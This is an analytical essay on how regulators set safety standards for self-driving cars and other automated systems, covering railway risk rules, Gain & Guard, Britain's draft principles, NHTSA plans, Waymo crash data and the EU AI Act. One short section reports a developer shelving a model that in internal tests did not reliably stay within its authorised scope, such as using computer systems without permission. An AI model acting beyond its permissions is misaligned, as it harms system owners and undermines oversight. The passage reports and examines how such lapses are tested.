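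On the road, people have a better reason to lose confidence in a machine quickly. If one driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus, every taxi with the same software may do so in the same situation. One human driver's mistake is much weaker evidence about other drivers. Shared software can also concentrate the harm. A thousand human drivers who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error on any day will average about one error a day between them. A thousand cars with the same fault, triggered by a rare event, could make no errors for 999 days and a thousand on the next. The average is the same, but a city's hospitals could cope with one serious error a day and not with a thousand at once. People can reasonably give that disaster more weight than the same number of scattered accidents.

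Some evidence suggests that people think about such failures. In *Perceived benefits and constraints in vehicle automation*, 1,205 Spanish drivers gave an average of 3.81 out of 5 to the statement that the systems could easily break down or be hacked. Liu, Wang and Vincent cite research showing that people find new, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic risks less acceptable. But neither they nor Shariff and colleagues varied whether the cars would fail together, so their surveys cannot show how much of the higher standard comes from this worry.

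People may also set a higher bar because they doubt the safety figures. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need billions of miles of driving to establish how much safer a self-driving car is, and the smaller the improvement, the more miles they would need. The first passengers must therefore rely on a very uncertain figure. In the experiments with Chinese and Korean students, lower trust explained why they were less willing to accept the risk of a self-driving car. They had read that the car was as safe as the average driver, but perhaps they did not believe it. A person who suspects that "five times as safe" really means "twice as safe" might ask for five to get two. If this is the reason for the higher bar, it should fall as reliable evidence accumulates.

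People also dislike giving up control. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* reports a 2016 survey of 618 Americans, in which 94.5 per cent wanted a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, even in a completely self-driving car. Control is useful if the person can correct the machine's mistakes. But Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. A slight change gives little protection against a large error, so people seem to value having a say for its own sake. That is reasonable, but a maker could give people a say without making the machine any safer.

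An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that a lower overall rate of severe harm is only a starting point, because robotaxis have blocked fire trucks and driven past stopped school buses. A fleet could reduce deaths across a city while making one street more dangerous, and the people on that street would still have grounds for complaint. Shariff and colleagues asked people what they would require before getting into a car, but a parent might require something different of a car that drives past a school.

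## Setting the standard an automated system must meet

A passenger may be content with an automated taxi that worries the parents outside a school, but a regulator can only authorise the taxi or refuse it. The regulator can use different kinds of test, which can give different results for the same taxi: a maximum failure rate, a comparison with the system the taxi replaces, a comparison with a specified kind of human driver, or a list of behaviours the taxi must show.

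### Three rules from the railways

Railway engineers faced this choice long before self-driving taxis existed. EN 50126, a European railway safety standard, describes three rules for deciding how much risk to accept.

Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, is an absolute criterion, meaning a fixed level with no comparison to another performer. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, for whom the standard gives a figure of 2 in 10,000 a year. On the assumption that people live with about 20 technical systems, each system may add a twentieth of that rate:

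2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, or 1 in 100,000.

Human driving would fail the minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) standard, since about 40,000 of 335 million Americans die on the roads each year, or 12 in 100,000. The MEM limit also depends on when it was calculated. Children in western Europe now die at roughly half the rate used in the standard, so repeating the calculation today would give a limit about half as high.

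GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") requires a new system to carry no more total risk than a comparable existing one. Suppose an old metro line has 4 serious accidents per billion passenger-kilometres, 3 from collisions and 1 from doors. A driverless replacement with 1 from collisions and 2 from doors would pass with a total of 3, although its doors cause twice as many serious accidents.

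ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British safety law and takes cost into account. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a barrier would prevent two deaths and the operator values preventing each at £2 million, the benefit is £4 million. The operator should clearly build the barrier if it costs £3 million and probably should if it costs £6 million, but need not if it costs £100 million. No court has fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

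The rules lead to different verdicts on a car that would halve American road deaths if everyone used it. The car would fail MEM, because 6 deaths per 100,000 people is still too many, even though 20,000 more people would survive each year. It would pass GAMAB, but so would a car barely better than today's drivers. It would pass ALARP only if the maker could not have made it safer at a reasonable price.

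### Safer on average and worse at night

Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* proposes a stricter comparison, called the Gain & Guard Rule. The organisation represents Americans who have lost relatives or been seriously injured in crashes. Under Gain, before a company can run a full-scale service, it must show at least a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes relative to human driving, averaged over all the conditions in which its vehicles may operate. Under Guard, none of those rates may be higher than the human rate in any single operational design domain, the engineering term for a set of conditions such as city streets by day in clear weather.

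In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, the organisation's policy counsel, Marco Conner, defends the tenfold figure by comparing driving with airline travel, which he says is up to 1,000 times safer per passenger-mile. He credits regulation for the difference. Regulation surely explains part of it, but air traffic controllers can also keep aircraft miles apart, which is impossible with cars and pedestrians. The MEM limit also supports the tenfold figure. If all American driving became ten times safer, about 1.2 people in 100,000 would die on the roads each year, which is close to that limit.

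A hypothetical example shows why Guard is included. Suppose 90 per cent of driving happens during the day, and the injury rates per million miles are as follows.

| | By day | By night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 20 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 |
| Machine | 4 | 30 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 |

The machine is 40 per cent safer on average but 50 per cent worse at night. A regulator who compares only averages would authorise it, while one who applies Guard would refuse, protecting people who walk home late from the added risk.

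Refusing the machine altogether would cause 4.4 more injuries per million miles, which is hard to justify to the people injured by day. The regulator could instead authorise the machine by day and leave the nights to human drivers. The average would then be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6, lower than with the machine driving at all hours. Guard would then protect people at night and also produce the fewest injuries overall. This works only because a regulator can separate day from night. If the machine were worse at detecting wheelchair users, a timetable would not help, since they use the same streets as everyone else. For such cases, Families for Safe Streets has a separate requirement that a company show its vehicles detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

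Both verdicts also depend on figures someone has to choose. If more than 37.5 per cent of driving took place at night, the machine would be worse than human drivers even on average. If the regulator had defined a single domain, "city streets at any hour", the machine would pass Guard, because 6.6 is less than 11. The next table applies several standards to the same machine. The fixed limit and the rates for careful drivers are invented.

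| Standard | Highest injury rate allowed | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 8 on average | 6.6 | Pass |
| GAMAB, compared with all human driving | 11 on average | 6.6 | Pass |
| Careful drivers, with rates of 5 by day and 12 by night | 5.7 on average | 6.6 | Fail |
| Gain | 1.1 on average | 6.6 | Fail |
| Guard | 10 by day and 20 by night | 4 and 30 | Fail |

The main practical objection to Guard is that regulators may not be able to measure it. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), whose author contributed to the framework and endorses it, points out that Americans drive about 100 million miles for every road death. A company might need hundreds of millions of miles in each domain to show that its cars cause no more deaths there than human drivers do, and safer cars would need even more because they crash less. The essay proposes judging each domain by more common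 events, such as injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations, and agreeing beforehand on the domains and the number of miles needed for a meaningful record. This would make Guard usable, though it assumes that a car with few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a human baseline, a standard based on the performance of a specified kind of person. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Act requires principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft statement, on which the government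 consulted from 17 June to 9 September.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards for automated vehicles: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a driver safer than average. Everyone who replied agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on most other points. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

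A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Department rejected any higher standard, partly because nobody had defined one measurably. When it asked people to describe better-than-careful driving, many listed the same behaviours as for careful driving. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation that uses the same baseline, and it expected extra demands to delay the vehicles and any safety improvements they might bring. These reasons concern convenience as well as safety, though delay is a real disadvantage in this kind of trade-off.

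The draft has ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
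9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The taxi in Santa Monica seems to have satisfied the first principle, since it was under the speed limit. The third, fourth and seventh principles cover Koopman's complaint, because a vehicle that predicts hazards should expect children near a school at drop-off. But the draft sets no speed or distance for that situation, so it leaves as much room for disagreement as "appropriate caution" did in the federal inquiry.

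The tenth principle defines the human baseline more precisely. If a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data must come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a tighter definition, under which the baseline would be a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An outsider could check who qualifies for that programme, but people can disagree about who counts as "careful".

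### Behaviours or numbers

Respondents had also suggested numerical targets, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department decided against a target. British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful crash rates. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Most importantly, the transport secretary has to decide before the vehicles are on the road, when their crash figures are not yet available.

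The last reason is a good argument for testing behaviour first, but it does not rule out checking the results against a number afterwards. The Act already requires the government to report each year on how safe the vehicles are. Without a number agreed in advance, ministers could call almost any record satisfactory.

The Department believes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan, gives reason to check this and proposes two tests, one of behaviour and one of crash rates. The behaviour test resembles a driving test, with set situations at several levels of difficulty. The crash-rate test uses a simulated town where dangerous events are much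 more frequent than on real roads, then corrects the results statistically. For example, if reckless lane changes are 100 times as common as in reality, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, free driving software that many researchers use. It passed 6 of 14 behaviour tests. It avoided a collision in all 50 cases where someone crossed at a marked crossing, but hit people who crossed elsewhere in 79 per cent of cases. A regulator who tested only marked crossings would have learned nothing about the kind of crossing that led to the Santa Monica crash. In the simulated town the software crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Commercial robotaxis are probably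 far better, so the result is more useful for judging the tests than for judging the industry.

Passing every test in a fixed set of situations is also weaker evidence than it looks. The software may respond differently each time, so the team ran each case three times and counted any collision as a failure. With 50 cases, that makes 150 runs, and a car that hit someone in 1 per cent of runs would still have about a 22 per cent chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) of passing them all.

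The behaviour test contains a human baseline too. The team graded some cases by how hard the car would have to brake, and discarded any that needed harder braking than human drivers achieved in the data. Discarding those cases is fair if the machine is replacing a human. But a machine can react faster than people, so the test doesn't measure whether it could have prevented crashes that no human could.

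In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology industry's trade body, techUK, supports the British draft's careful driver standard and its use of behaviours, and asks for further guidance and for flexibility in applying the principles. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, want firmer wording. They think that a duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful driver standard, and that vehicles should take active steps to minimise risk instead of merely seeking to minimise it. They have a point about the drafting, because the Department says that better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but the sixth principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk, which suggests that some increase would be acceptable. By October 2026 the Department was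 analysing the responses. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

### The American plan

The American regulator, NHTSA, also plans to list "behavioral competencies", but with stricter tests. The Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned rules describes tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and measures to predict and track the safety results of each competency. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, quotes NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, as wanting manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

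With this kind of certainty, engineers can again build to a written requirement, and an inspector does not have to ask what a careful person would have done. For simple rules, such as always stopping for a school bus, engineers could also try to raise the probability that the software handling the rule is fault-free. But a manufacturer can also train a car to pass a published test, and if the test situations never change, a perfect score may show only that the car has learned them.

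The plan is at an early stage. The agenda listed a first request for comments for October 2026, and Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, covers a proposal on vehicle lighting and a December workshop on automated driving but mentions no such request. NHTSA is spending $5 million on a three-year partnership to develop a national performance standard, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. Companies are expanding their services before the agency has decided how to test their vehicles.

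### What the crash records show

The most recent independent comparison is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund. It covers four cities from 2021 to 2024. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower for these crashes and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries.

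Those figures required a good deal of judgement. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which came to 22 per cent of 736 crashes across several companies. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, its rate would have been 2.56 per million miles, still 37 per cent below the human rate. The size of Waymo's advantage depends on these judgements, but the researchers would have had to misjudge a great many crashes to produce an advantage where none existed.

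The comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which was still a preprint awaiting a journal's decision, has several limitations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, although 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. This does not obviously favour Waymo, since city streets usually have more crashes per mile. The cars also often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. No other company publishes the mileage needed for a similar calculation. Crash counts also miss cars that block ambulances or pass stopped school buses, as an opinion article in Streetsblog USA points out. The study's human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so it does not show whether Waymo's cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers.

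Waymo, the industry's leader, would fail Gain & Guard if the rule's tenfold threshold applies to deaths, injuries and crashes separately, as its wording suggests. A vehicle with 68 per cent fewer crashes is 1/0.32, or about 3 times, as safe, and one with 81 per cent fewer injury crashes is about 5 times as safe. Changing Lanes argues that the threshold is reasonable because Waymo already seems to meet it. The essay cites the company's own figures for more than 220 million miles, which show 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in serious-injury crashes is a nearly seventeenfold improvement, but the reduction in injury crashes is less than sixfold.

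A safety record is harder to judge when it is based on few crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven much less. If human drivers would have had 2.9 crashes over the same distance in Austin and Waymo had 3, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 80 per cent lower than the human rate to three times as high, because counts that small vary so much by chance. That evidence is too weak to justify either suspending the service or declaring it safe.

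### The cost of waiting

Regulators must also decide what to do while the evidence accumulates. The best-known argument against waiting is the RAND projection described in the previous section, which supported allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver. Kalra and Groves varied how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Over the long run, waiting saved no lives under any of these conditions, and in the worst cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Waiting did little harm only if the cars improved rapidly without being in wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

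A simplified calculation shows what the argument depends on. With 40,000 deaths a year, a car that is 10 per cent safer and does 20 per cent of the driving saves

40,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 800 lives a year,

or 8,000 over ten years. A car that is 90 per cent safer and does half of the driving saves 40,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18,000 lives a year. If early use brings the better car forward by two years, it saves another 36,000 lives, far more than the early cars save directly. But if early crashes frighten people and delay the better car by one year, the 18,000 lives lost outweigh the 8,000 saved. The dispute is therefore mostly about how engineers learn and how the public reacts.

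One objection is that engineers can learn from limited use. Families for Safe Streets would let companies run supervised pilots with cars that are two or four times as safe as human drivers, but would keep the tenfold requirement for full commercial service. Changing Lanes presents this as an answer to RAND. The pilots would preserve some of the learning, but the tenfold requirement would still give up the lives that a large fleet of cars four times as safe could save, so the objection only weakens the argument.

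Another objection to allowing any improvement is that regulators might admit cars that were actually worse, because small improvements, as noted earlier, take the most driving to prove. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a company whose car was 10 per cent safer would have to drive it about 27 billion miles to have even a 50 per cent chance of showing, at the usual level of confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. A car that was ten times as safe would have a good chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, which would be enough to show this at the same level of confidence.

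The argument is also based only on total deaths, not on who gets hurt. And it assumes that the alternative to early machines is human driving as it is today, but a city could meanwhile lower its speed limits or build better crossings.

Few people in this debate ask for perfection. The Department for Transport says it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions. The chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expected the machines to be "flawless" while quietly accepting human drivers' record. The surveys in the previous section, however, suggest that people want a large improvement on human driving, a demanding standard that a machine could meet.

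### From "free of errors" to "appropriate"

The European Union first proposed stricter language for other kinds of automated decision, then relaxed it. The main duties in its AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether a person can repay a loan. Article 10 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal required the data for training and testing such systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The final text of 2024 requires the data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose".

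The requirement as originally worded was impossible to meet for many tasks. To call a dataset of offensive comments free of errors, someone must be able to say which labels are wrong, and raters disagree about that. Slips, where a rater gives a label other than their usual one, are also hard to remove. Jigsaw's raters made them about 12 per cent of the time. If a company asked each rater three times and took the most common answer, and the slips were independent, the error rate would fall to about 4 per cent. Asking five times would lower it to about 1.4 per cent, but no number of repeats would bring it to zero.

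This also shows a difficulty with the final wording. Another round of labelling is always possible, so "the best extent possible", taken literally, would require endless work. A court would presumably read a limit of reasonable effort into it. ALARP makes that limit explicit, with a rule for comparing the cost of another round with its benefit. The reference to purpose improves the wording, because a mislabelled joke matters less in a study of slang than in a filter that suspends people's accounts.

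Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which suppliers must declare in their instructions for use. Tasks differ in difficulty, which is a good reason not to set one number for every system. If the best possible lending program is wrong 30 per cent of the time on the available information, a legal minimum of 80 per cent accuracy would ban it, while in an easier task a program could reach 80 per cent and still make many avoidable errors. But a supplier that chooses its own "appropriate" figure has an incentive to choose one it already meets. Declaring the figure at least lets customers compare products and lets a regulator check the claim, as long as both know which cases the supplier tested.

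### A developer's own standard

Developers of the most advanced AI models often decide for themselves what standard a model must meet. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model leaves its scope when it does something its instructions or permissions do not allow, such as using a computer system without permission. OpenAI evidently took its standard seriously enough to give up a product launch.

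Still, an outsider could not apply "reliably" without knowing how many lapses are too many and how serious each one is. If a model stayed within its scope in all of 1,000 independent tests, a statistician could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it strays less than about 3 times in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would stray about 3,000 times. That might be tolerable for a model that drafts emails, but not for one with access to other companies' computers. A company that writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results can also change the standard whenever holding back becomes too expensive.

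### What a usable standard must state

If a standard stated six things, regulators could apply it without asking its authors for an opinion. The table shows how fully the British draft and the Gain & Guard framework state them.

| What someone must state | British draft | Gain & Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safe and legal driving, and safer roads overall | Far fewer deaths, injuries and crashes, and eventually almost no deaths |
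| Information | Evidence from simulations, test tracks and roads | Standardised data from each stage of testing |
| Comparison | Careful and competent human drivers | Human driving |
| Tolerated failures | No figure | A tenth of the human rates |
| Affected groups | No "disproportionate" increase in risk for any group | No domain worse than human driving, and equal detection of different kinds of people |
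| Who decides | The transport secretary, using principles that Parliament must approve | Regulators, at every stage |

The six points matter most where people outside the vehicle, such as children beside the road, bear the risk. They cannot adjust the vehicle's settings, unlike a passenger, who can choose a gentler ride within fixed limits.

A standard can be exact enough for an inspector to check from the vehicle's log. On school streets, for example, it might require the vehicle to pass a queue of waiting cars at no more than 15 mph whenever children are near the road at drop-off or pick-up time. By the rough calculation in the first section, a car that braked where the Santa Monica taxi did would have stopped in time from just under 16 mph. Slowing from 17 mph to 15 over a 500-foot stretch would delay the passenger by less than three seconds. A company that thinks the limit is too low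 would have to say what higher speed it wants and how much extra risk to the children it considers acceptable.
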